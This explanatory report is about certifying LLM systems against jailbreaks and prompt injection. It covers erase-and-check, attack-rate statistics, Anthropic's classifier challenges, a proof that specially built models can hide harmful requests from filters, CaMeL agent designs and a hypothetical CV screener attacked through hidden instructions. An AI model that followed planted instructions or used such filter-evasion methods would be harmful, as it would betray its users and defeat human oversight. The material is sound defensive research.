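Since nobody can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what a deployed agent can do, such as by allowing only listed commands and asking a person to confirm risky ones. A CV screener that can only write a score to a database cannot carry out an attacker's command, though a backdoor could still raise an applicant's score.

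## Why resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection is hard to certify

A certificate against poisoning must state exactly how many training samples the attacker may change and what counts as a different output. Certificates for images also define the attacker's limits and what counts as a failure. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of either for jailbreaks. For prompt injection, a provider can at least define some failures exactly, such as an email sent to an unauthorised address, and the strongest guarantees available for language models depend on such definitions.

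### What a proof would need

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that the move from image classifiers to large language models (LLMs) has made security problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Definition comes first, because a security property must be stated precisely before it can be proved.

Limiting the changes to an image makes sense because the right answer depends on the original. A photograph of a cat should still be labelled a cat after a slight change, but replacing it with a photograph of a dog would change the correct label, so it would not be an attack. A jailbreak has no original input that it must stay close to. If a chatbot must never give instructions for making a weapon, that rule holds whatever the user types, so the perturbation set contains every possible text.

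The size of that set is only part of the difficulty. Verifiers can sometimes check every permitted version of a photograph, however many there are, because the versions form a simple box around the original. Nobody has found a comparable shape for all text, which includes long conversations, foreign languages and computer code.

An exact definition of failure would sort every output into acceptable and unacceptable, but whether an output is harmful depends on context. For example, a benefits office assistant that explains which medical evidence supports a disability claim gives honest and fraudulent claimants the same help in the same words. Researchers first used crude rules that searched answers for certain phrases, and now mostly use another language model as a judge. A provider could adopt such a judge as its definition of harm, but a proof would then show only that the system never produces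 an output that this particular judge would flag.

Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what it would mean for a model "never" to produce certain knowledge, because the same knowledge can take so many forms. This is their answer to the suggestion that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since a model only has to avoid certain content, whatever the context. It seems fair to say, as another reply does, that researchers have moved from a toy problem to the real one. But the proofs were for the toy problem, so this doesn't help a provider who needs a certificate.

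### What a narrow proof covers

One way to get a proof is to assume a limited attacker. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) did this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* for attackers who add tokens to a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, works with any filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe.

In the simplest version, the attacker can add text only at the end. The method deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens, and runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version. If the filter objects to any of them, the system rejects the prompt. Writing $h=1$ when the filter objects and $P_{-i}$ for the prompt without its last $i$ tokens, the result is

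$$E_d(P)=\max_{0\le i\le d} h(P_{-i}).$$

For the proof, suppose the filter classifies a request $P$ as harmful and an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to it. One of the shortened versions is then exactly $P$, so the filter flags it, whichever tokens the attacker adds.

The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on undisguised harmful requests. On a standard collection of such requests, it was 92 per cent with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100 per cent with a small classifier trained for the task. False alarms become more common, however, because cutting a harmless prompt short can make it look harmful, as when "How do I kill a process that has frozen?" becomes "How do I kill". With up to 20 deletions, the Llama 2 version labelled 97 per cent of safe prompts correctly, so a service with 10,000 harmless requests a day would turn away about 300.

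The method quickly becomes impractical as the attacker gets more freedom over where to add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens and up to 20 deletions, the filter has to check 21 versions if the added tokens must come at the end, about 1,800 if they can form a single block anywhere in the prompt, and more than $5\times10^{20}$ if they can be scattered.

The certificate also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it, or one who adds more than 20 tokens. It gives no protection against a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise even with nothing added. It also covers only the filter's verdict on the prompt, not what the model would write. Kumar and colleagues' proof is valid for additions of limited length, but most people trying to misuse a chatbot wouldn't keep to that limit.

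### What an attack success rate measures

Without a general proof, providers rely on attack tests, and the attack success rate depends heavily on how testers count successes. Suppose they try 100 forbidden requests 50 times each, and 60 of the 5,000 attempts succeed, spread over 20 of the requests. The success rate is 1.2 per cent per attempt and 20 per cent per request. If a single forbidden answer counts as a breach, the testers have breached the system.

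Test results also depend on the testers' skill and resources. For image classifiers, automated gradient attacks are usually stronger than anything a person would find. Rando and colleagues report that for language models the best attacks still tend to come from human experts, partly because text is discrete, which makes gradients a poor guide. A failed automated attack on a language model is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack on an image classifier, and a test report has to state who the testers were, how long they worked, and what tools and access they had.

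Someone then has to decide which attempts succeeded. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers under attack, of which 10 are harmful. A judge that correctly flags 8 of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will count about 28 successes, nearly three times the true number. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if its content is harmless.

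Errors where the judge misses harmful answers are more dangerous. If the provider also uses that judge as its safety filter, the filter blocks everything the judge would have flagged. The two harmful answers it cannot recognise reach the user, yet the measured attack success rate is zero. Rando and colleagues warn of this kind of artificial correlation between a defence and its evaluation. People should check a sample of the answers, including ones the judge passed, although Rando and colleagues point out that non-experts also struggle to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

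### From one attempt to many

The upper bound of 0.1 per cent that a provider gets from 3,000 random attempts without a success sounds reassuring until one considers how often an attacker can try. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

After 693 attempts, the attacker already has an even chance.

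The provider might instead want to show that a thousand attempts have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing any success. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.005 per cent. To establish that with 95 per cent confidence, the provider would need about 58,400 random attempts without a success. The ratio is the same for other numbers, because

$$\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95}\approx 58.4.$$

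A test meant to cover a given number of attempts under these conditions must therefore include about 58 times as many. For a service that receives a million hostile requests a year, the test would need more than 58 million attempts.

These calculations treat all attempts alike, but an average success rate of 0.1 per cent could mean that every prompt works once in a thousand tries or that one prompt in a thousand works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that prompt can reuse it and publish it for others.

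Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this variation between prompts to estimate risks too rare to appear in a test. They measure the elicitation probability of each prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If prompts $1$ to $n$ have elicitation probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the chance of at least one bad answer when the model answers each of them once is

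$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

Most of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest values. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

Let $Q$ be the probability of a bad answer that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Suppose $Q$ is about one in 9 million when $n$ is 100 and about one in 163,000 when $n$ is 1,000. Then $-\ln Q$ falls from 16 to 12, a drop of one quarter. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in $n$, it reaches 9 when $n$ is 10,000 and 6.75 when $n$ is 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should then produce a bad answer about once in 850 tries, although a test of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have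 produced none. Testers can measure such small probabilities without sampling millions of answers, because they can calculate the probability of one specific output directly from the model's token probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86 per cent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes the figure was 72 per cent, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. In most experiments they forecast the probability that the model would produce one exact sentence, not the broader probability that it would give any useful instructions. Smaller experiments that forecast the broader probability also gave fairly accurate results.

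A forecast that may be wrong by a factor of ten is good enough for deciding whether a risk deserves attention, but it would be hard to defend as proof that a system meets a threshold. More seriously, the forecast assumes that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal changes that source with every attempt, so neither their formula nor the bound from 3,000 failures applies. Attackers who adapt to a particular safeguard have defeated many published defences, and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, note that large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks on every frontier model evaluated.

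### Tests of Anthropic's classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its defences against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic trains these separate models on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The screening is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

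Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. According to Anthropic's online summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 of them actively took part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a strategy that got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model, and nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unprotected model's.

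One report at first appeared to describe a universal jailbreak. In fact, a programming error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had signaled it to stop. The classifier had worked, so testing it alone would have missed the error.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained a more practical version, which refused over 95 per cent of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7 per cent more computation.

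Anthropic then opened a public challenge with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four teams got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The earlier test, which found no universal jailbreak, had used a different version of the system, different attackers and different questions.

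Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, since a strategy that works for only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. That definition of failure is sensible for this threat but wouldn't suit most high-risk systems. If one manipulated answer can make a claimant lose their benefits, the provider has to count each failure.

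Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found weaknesses in the earlier design and tested three replacements. The replacements judge each answer together with the request that led to it, because some answers look harmless on their own. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is a strategy that gets the model to answer more than five of the target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Computing cost is the amount of computation the safeguard itself uses, relative to the earlier design.

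| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Joint check of request and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

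In an estimated 1,736 hours of attack on the final version, attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and no universal jailbreak. Its low cost is a clear improvement, but the evidence that it is more secure than the earlier design is weaker than it looks from the fourth column. If the two designs were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 15 per cent chance of finding no more than one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final version. The attempts were not independent, because attackers build on what they have learned, and Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

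The attackers' skill mattered more than any of these figures. In 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, participants in the reward programme found no jailbreak that made it answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, though Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. The paper also thanks two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, for attacking various versions.

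These tests show that a large group of motivated people, working for a known time, found very little. A provider could reasonably include that result in its technical documentation, but it does not establish the probability that the next expert will fail.

### Why no filter can be relied on for every model

The classifiers are filters, and a filter cannot guarantee safety for every model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models accept harmful prompts that no sufficiently fast filter can tell from innocent ones.

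The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a way of sealing a message so that anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computation. The standard version starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. The result is

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n .$$

Here $n$ is the product of two secret primes. With $n=77$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, a person who doesn't know the primes has to do ten squarings, one after another, to get the answer, 16. The sender knows that $77=7\times11$ and can use a shortcut. By Euler's theorem, only the remainder of the exponent after division by $6\times10=60$ matters. Since $2^{10}=1{,}024$ leaves a remainder of 4, the answer is $2^4=16$. With a very large $n$ and billions of squarings, the shortcut still takes the sender almost no time, while everyone else has to work for a long time, even with many computers running in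 parallel.

In Ball and colleagues' construction, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to such a puzzle as the key. The attacker then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in the apparently random word choices of an ordinary prompt. A specially built model recovers the puzzle, takes the time needed to solve it and carries out the request. A filter that must run much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle, and without the solution it cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one.

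The result depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The filter must be significantly faster than the model, and it cannot look inside the model while in use. Ball and colleagues justify the difference in speed by asking why anyone with an equally capable, trusted filter would still use the untrusted model. They extend the result to every filter that runs in a feasible time when the model cooperates with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one.

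They also prove that for any model, there is another whose outputs are harmful but look the same as the first model's to every efficient output filter, even if the filter is allowed more computing time than the model. The harm is hidden behind a puzzle, so the theorem concerns outputs whose danger takes an enormous amount of work to recognise. A loose real-world analogy is a complex business plan with a hidden discriminatory effect.

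These theorems are limited as a guide to practice mainly because they concern models built to defeat filters. They do not show that an ordinary chatbot decodes hidden puzzles, or that no filter can work well for it. Ball and colleagues accept that the construction is contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This warning is most relevant to a provider that buys a model from a supplier it cannot trust.

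Despite these theorems, filters can still make attacks rarer and harder to carry out, as the tests of Anthropic's classifiers suggest. The theorems also don't cover filters with access to the model's internal calculations. Cunningham and colleagues' final version includes such a filter, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it generates text, which adds almost no computation. Nobody has proved that this filter is secure, but the theorems don't rule it out.

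Ball and colleagues also acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. For example, ordinary software can detect an unauthorised payment by comparing the recipient with an approved list. A provider can therefore restrict what a system does instead of trying to judge every text it reads.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Language models increasingly work as agents that use tools such as email, databases and payment systems. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They assume that attackers can fool the model and design the rest of the system accordingly.

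In one of their designs, for a system that sorts documents, a separate model reads each document and may return only a yes or a no, for example on whether it is an invoice. Another part of the system then emails the files marked "yes" to the accounts department. A malicious file can cause the model to wrongly mark it as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats other files or make the system send them to a stranger.

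CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, allows more complicated tasks. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and labels every value with its origin. It can apply a security policy to those labels before each use of a tool.

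Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office asks the assistant to read a claimant's letter, find the proposed appointment date and email a confirmation to the address on file. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the letter, uses the quarantined model to extract the date, and sends the email. If the letter contains an instruction to forward the whole case file to somebody else, the quarantined model may well be influenced by it, but it can only return a value. The system does not forward the file because the program contains no step that does so.

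Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It requires the system to use its tools only as set out in a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information. The property holds for any letter, so the provider doesn't need a perturbation set. Failure also has an exact definition: any tool use the plan does not allow. The two things missing for jailbreaks are available here because the guarantee concerns the system's actions, not the meaning of the text.

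### Gaps in the guarantee

Untrusted text can still change the values in the plan. In the example, the letter could make the quarantined model return the wrong date. If the program took the email address from the letter instead of the file, an attacker could choose the recipient, and only a security policy that restricted recipients would stop the message. How well such a policy works depends on the person who writes it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email, an injected prompt may still cause it to send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

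A plan can also contain alternatives, such as approving a routine request or referring an unusual one to a caseworker. Text that makes an unusual request look routine will lead the program to approve it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the design to agents that operate a computer, calls this branch steering and found that some weaknesses remained even with additional defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues do not count it as a violation of control-flow integrity, because both branches were in the plan. They are right by their definition, but a claimant can still lose money when the program takes the wrong branch.

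The design treats the user's input as trusted, so it offers no protection against a user who attacks the system. If a caseworker types a jailbreak, it reaches the privileged model directly. The provider needs other safeguards, such as access rights that limit what any caseworker's request can do, whether or not such a user falls under Article 15.

The software that enforces the rules may also have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that nobody has proved that CaMeL tracks information correctly in every program the privileged model might write. They found cases in which secret information could escape without a label, for instance through the effect of a step that the program skips. *Operationalizing CaMeL* attributes part of the difficulty to the programming language Python, which has several features that make programs hard to analyse in advance. Garby and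 colleagues built an alternative in a small language of their own and used the proof checker Lean to verify its guarantees about information flow. In 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks, two attacks succeeded, so the verified guarantees evidently did not exclude everything that the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

Combining secure agents can also produce an insecure system. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which a coordinating agent gave tasks to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The database agent and the coordinator both handled an instruction planted in the database as data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user and sent personal data to an outsider. They proved that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, the same problem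 exists in every such hierarchy of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted data.

Multi-CaMeL gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Its developers tested it with five language models and 949 attacks on each. On average, 12.9 per cent of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own protection, and none with multi-CaMeL.

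For each model, zero successes in 949 attempts give a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.4 per cent on the success rate, and only for attacks like those in the test. One of the models, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 without any added protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it would resist stronger attacks. The two results deserve different weight because the test is the only evidence for the unprotected model, while the main evidence for multi-CaMeL is an argument about its design that covers every text. For multi-CaMeL, the test checks that the programmers implemented the design correctly.

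### The cost in usefulness

A system that must write its plan before reading the data can do less. It cannot carry out a request such as "do whatever this letter asks", because the design prevents it from taking instructions from the data. It also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions before the agents worked reasonably well.

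On 112 professional tasks with several agents, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. If this pattern continues, the design will reduce task success less as models improve, without any weakening of its rules.

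These figures leave out part of the loss of usefulness, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any security policies. These policies stop an attacker from choosing an email's recipient or contents. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. The loss is also large for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where each step depends on what appeared after the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* reports that the larger commercial models kept at most 57 per cent of their performance.

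A provider could instead allow a more flexible agent and ask a person to confirm its risky actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded staff may approve unsafe actions. If an assistant asks for confirmation 200 times a day and one request is malicious, the person has to notice it among 199 others that look much the same. Confirmation works better when there are few requests, and a design that already excludes most actions can reduce their number.

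In many high-risk systems, the greatest harm comes from a wrong output, such as a score, rather than from an action. If a benefits office uses a model to score how severe a disability is, the model must read the claimant's documents, which is also where an attacker would put an instruction. CaMeL can prevent the documents from making the system delete a record or contact a stranger, but it cannot ensure that the score is right, because the plan requires the score to depend on the documents. The same is true of a program that ranks CVs. The provider can restrict the score to a valid range, have one model score each document separately, and send surprising results to a caseworker, but it still needs attack tests to find out whether a hidden sentence can change the score.

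## Stating a robustness claim that can be checked and kept current

A provider that has tested its CV screener against attacks still has to tell employers what the results mean. Nobody can check a brochure's claim that the product is "robust against adversarial attacks". If a researcher uses a line of hidden text to get an unqualified applicant shortlisted, the provider can answer that it meant other attacks, or that a product that fails once in a thousand times is still robust.

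### What a claim has to name

A checkable claim specifies the exact version of the system, including its settings and any model inside it. It states the threat model and the attacker's budget, and defines failure precisely enough that two testers would count the same cases. It gives the result with its uncertainty, lists what the provider left out, and has an expiry date.

Buyers of secure chips already get most of this. The EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, the EUCC, builds on Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of digital products. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), which set up the scheme, requires a public report with each certificate. The report identifies the product's version and components, its settings during the tests, the threats the product addresses, the assumptions about its surroundings and the certificate's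 period of validity. The manufacturer must promise to advertise the product as certified only within that scope, and to sell only products "strictly identical" to the certified one.

A Common Criteria evaluation mainly tests whether an attacker with given resources can break the product, so its report does not have to include a success rate. A claim about a language model also needs a success rate, because the same hidden instruction can fail on one CV and work on the next.

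### A screener and its attackers

In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), written with bank staff, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues describe a typical recruitment system. Software extracts the relevant information from each CV, converts it into numbers to compare with the job description, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist. A language model from an outside supplier can do much of this work. Human resources staff make the final decision.

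This section uses a simple system of this type as its example. The product and all its test results, costs and usage figures are invented. Version 3.2 of the screener scores each CV from 0 to 100, and the 20 highest-scoring of 500 applicants go to a recruiter.

The attacker is an applicant who wants a place on the shortlist that their qualifications would not earn. They know that a language model reads the CVs and can find out which one. They control everything in their file, including text that a recruiter would not notice, but they never see their score and can apply only once for each vacancy. They have three weeks of spare time and a chatbot subscription. They can practise on the supplier's model at home, so the one-application limit does not restrict how many versions they try.

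The threat model leaves out applicants who invent a degree, a lie that could fool a human reader too. It also leaves out dishonest staff and tampering with the supplier's model. The screener scores each CV separately, so an applicant cannot use their own CV to lower a rival's score directly.

The provider counts a failure when a CV reaches the shortlist only because of the hidden instruction. Testers therefore have to score every CV twice, once with the instruction and once without. Counting every change in score would include harmless ones, such as a move from 41 to 42, and counting every manipulated CV on the shortlist would include good applicants who would have been there anyway.

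### Two tests that answer different questions

The screener has three safeguards. Its parser turns each page into an image and reads only the text that appears there, which removes white text on a white background. A detector then looks for instructions in that text and sends suspicious CVs to a recruiter instead of rejecting them. Finally, the provider has trained the scoring model to ignore instructions in a CV.

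For the first test, the provider takes 3,000 random CVs that missed a shortlist and adds a randomly chosen instruction from a library of known tricks to each one. Six reach the shortlist, a rate of 0.2 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate for such attempts is below 0.4 per cent. This result applies to applicants who copy a trick from the internet.

The provider also hires specialists to find a new trick, and gives them the design documents and a test copy of the system. After three weeks, they find a method that works on 9 of 50 CVs, or 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that method on similar CVs is roughly 9 to 31 per cent, but this interval does not predict what another team would find.

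Pooling the results would give 15 successes in 3,050 attempts, or 0.5 per cent. That figure would not be the success rate of any actual attacker, and the large number of easy tests would obscure the specialists' success.

### Rating an attack by the effort it takes

Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the manual for evaluators, measures the effort behind an attack as its "attack potential". The evaluator awards points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment that the attack requires. Time scores range from 0 points for a day or less to 19 for more than six months. A layman's expertise scores 0 and an expert's scores 6. Knowledge scores range from 0 for public information to 11 for closely guarded secrets.

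A total of up to 9 points is Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. The product fails if an attack succeeds with no more effort than the product is supposed to resist. If a known weakness takes more effort than that to exploit, the evaluator records it as a residual vulnerability. This resembles residual risk under the AI Act, but risk under the Act depends on the probability and severity of harm, which effort alone does not determine.

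The table applies the real points to the specialists' invented method, before and after somebody publishes it.

| Factor | Finding the method | Using it after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a month: 4 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted design documents: 3 | Public: 0 |
| Access | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
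| Total | 17 (Moderate) | 1 (Basic) |

The EUCC has five levels of vulnerability analysis. Levels 1 and 2 correspond to "substantial" assurance, and levels 3 to 5 to "high". If the specialists' method were the easiest successful attack, the screener could still pass at level 3. Once a working CV template appeared on a forum, the screener would fail even level 1.

### What carries over to AI

The five factors are a good checklist for any attack test because they make testers record what a successful attack required. Common Criteria also requires test records detailed enough for another evaluator to repeat the tests and get an equivalent result. The points would need revision. The manual describes them as "not mathematically proven" and says evaluators should adjust them to the technology.

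Smartcards already have their own version, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It also covers test samples whose secrets the evaluators know, which is roughly comparable to having white-box access to a model. As of January 2025, the EUCC listed such specialised guidance for only two product groups, smartcards and hardware devices with security boxes. Most other products could reach levels 4 and 5 only in exceptional cases, so a language model would need its own guidance.

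That guidance would have to give more weight to the effort needed to repeat an attack. A thief who extracts the key from one smartcard may have to do much of the work again for the next. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares rating methods in slides on connected products. The smartcard method gives separate points for finding an attack and for using it again. GlobalPlatform calls the scaling of attacks "catastrophic" and treats remote attacks as much more important than physical ones. An attacker can use a hidden instruction remotely and copy it with almost no effort.

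An attack can also work on a model it was not made for, as Szegedy and colleagues found with images. Such transfer is unreliable, but several competing screeners may use the same supplier's model. A method developed against one could then work against the others, and keeping the screener's own design secret would offer little protection.

AI also makes attacks easier to find. Common Criteria recognises that free tools can let people with little skill carry out an expert's attack, and that new technology can make an old weakness easier to exploit. A language model can do both. If an applicant could use one to write and test variations overnight, the method in the table would lose its 4 points for time and 6 for expertise. Its total would fall from 17 to 7, which is Basic, even though nobody had published anything.

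Another difficulty is that the manual's basic model leaves out attacks that rely on unlikely chance events, though an evaluator can use them to justify a different rating. With language models, chance affects almost every attack, so a claim should give both the effort and the success rate. The specialists' result should therefore be given as 17 points for effort and success on 18 per cent of CVs, because either number alone would mislead.

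The EUCC's certificate covers a fixed product for up to five years in most cases, which suits a chip better than a model that changes every few months. EN 17640, a lighter European method, may be more practical. It sets skill levels for evaluators and estimates the work for each task, so that an evaluation fits into a planned period (iTeh Standards, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products*, 2022). A provider could repeat such a test after each major update, though the result would not show what an attacker could do with more time than the evaluators had.

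### When safeguards fail together

Suppose three safeguards each miss 1 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability $0.01^3$, or one in a million. If they all miss the same attacks, 1 per cent get through, which is ten thousand times as many.

Even a small overlap matters. Suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses are attacks that defeat all three, and the remaining misses are independent. The share that gets through is then about

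$$0.1\times0.01+(0.9\times0.01)^3\approx0.001,$$

or one in a thousand. Engineers call this common-cause failure. To support the one-in-a-million figure directly, a provider would need about three million random attempts without a success. It is much easier to check whether the safeguards fail independently, by recording which attacks each one misses.

In the screener's test of 3,000 manipulated CVs, the parser let 150 instructions through, or 5 per cent. Tested alone on all 3,000, the detector missed 120, or 4 per cent. With both switched off, the instructions moved 150 CVs onto the shortlist, or 5 per cent. Multiplying the three rates gives a predicted success rate of 0.01 per cent, or 0.3 successes in 3,000 attempts. In the full system, however, the detector missed 30 of the 150 instructions that got past the parser, and 6 of those CVs reached the shortlist, twenty times the predicted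 number.

One possible explanation is that the same instructions are difficult for all three safeguards. A sentence in small print, worded like the rest of the CV, is visible to the parser and looks harmless to the detector. Safeguards that work in different ways should fail together less often. A detector built on the same language model as the scorer may well fail on the same inputs, whereas a parser that uses ordinary software tends to fail for other reasons. But an attacker who can practise will look for inputs that get past all three, so safeguards that fail independently in a random test may still fail together in an attack.

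Common Criteria warns that one vulnerability can make another easier to exploit, so a combination deserves a lower rating than its parts. When evaluators join two tested products, they must check the assumptions behind the earlier results. For example, they may have dismissed a weakness because an operating system service was switched off, but the combined product may switch it on. A screener's provider should likewise check whether its supplier tested the model on whole documents or only on typed questions.

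### When the model itself fails

The screener can only write a score for the CV it is reading. As in CaMeL, this restriction prevents other harmful actions but cannot make the score correct.

A recruiter who reads the 20 shortlisted CVs may notice that someone lacks the necessary experience. But the recruiter never sees the applicant in 21st place, who was displaced by the manipulated CV. Rejecting that CV helps the displaced applicant only if the system then moves them up. Recruiters may also read less critically if they already know a CV scored 94, so the provider could show them the CV before the score. The provider should test the recruiters' review as it tests the other safeguards. For example, if it mixes 60 manipulated CVs into real shortlists and recruiters reject 40, a third get through.

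If the model becomes unreliable, the employer can fall back on reading every CV, but 500 CVs at three minutes each take 25 hours. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) includes human fallback and manual override in a list of checks for compliance with the Act. It classifies both as controls, which concern procedures and safeguards, rather than as tests of how the system behaves. An assessor could therefore confirm that a fallback exists without finding out whether the employer has enough staff to carry it out, which a timed rehearsal would show.

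These figures allow a rough estimate of the residual risk. Suppose the screener processes 100,000 applications a year, and 1,000 contain a hidden instruction and would otherwise miss the shortlist. At the upper limit of 0.4 per cent, about four would reach the shortlist, and one or two would get past the recruiter. If all 1,000 used the specialists' method, about 180 would reach the shortlist and 60 would get past the recruiter. If the provider noticed after a month and employers switched to reading CVs themselves, about five would get past the recruiter. Noticing a new attack quickly therefore matters more here than slightly improving the detector.

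### From evidence to a defensible claim

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or secure enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them in industries such as nuclear power and railways. Each case starts with an overall claim, divides it into narrower ones, and links each of those to its evidence and assumptions.

For the screener, the overall claim might be that hidden instructions pose an acceptable risk in recruitment for office jobs. It could rest on three narrower claims: that known tricks rarely work, that a successful trick does limited harm, and that the provider will notice new tricks in time. The random test supports the first claim, and the permissions and the recruiters' trial support the second. Nothing described so far supports the third. Setting out the argument makes this gap easy to see, while a thick file of test reports could hide it.

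Recent proposals for AI can help providers collect the evidence. Buscemi and colleagues divide the Act's requirements into smaller ones and link each to checks on the data, the model, the provider's processes or the finished product. Punzi and colleagues turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for providers of recruitment systems. Both could keep a provider from forgetting something important. But Buscemi and colleagues list only one check specifically for robustness to attacks, red teaming, and an afternoon of it would satisfy that check. In an assurance case, the provider has to explain why the amount of testing and its result are good enough for the intended use.

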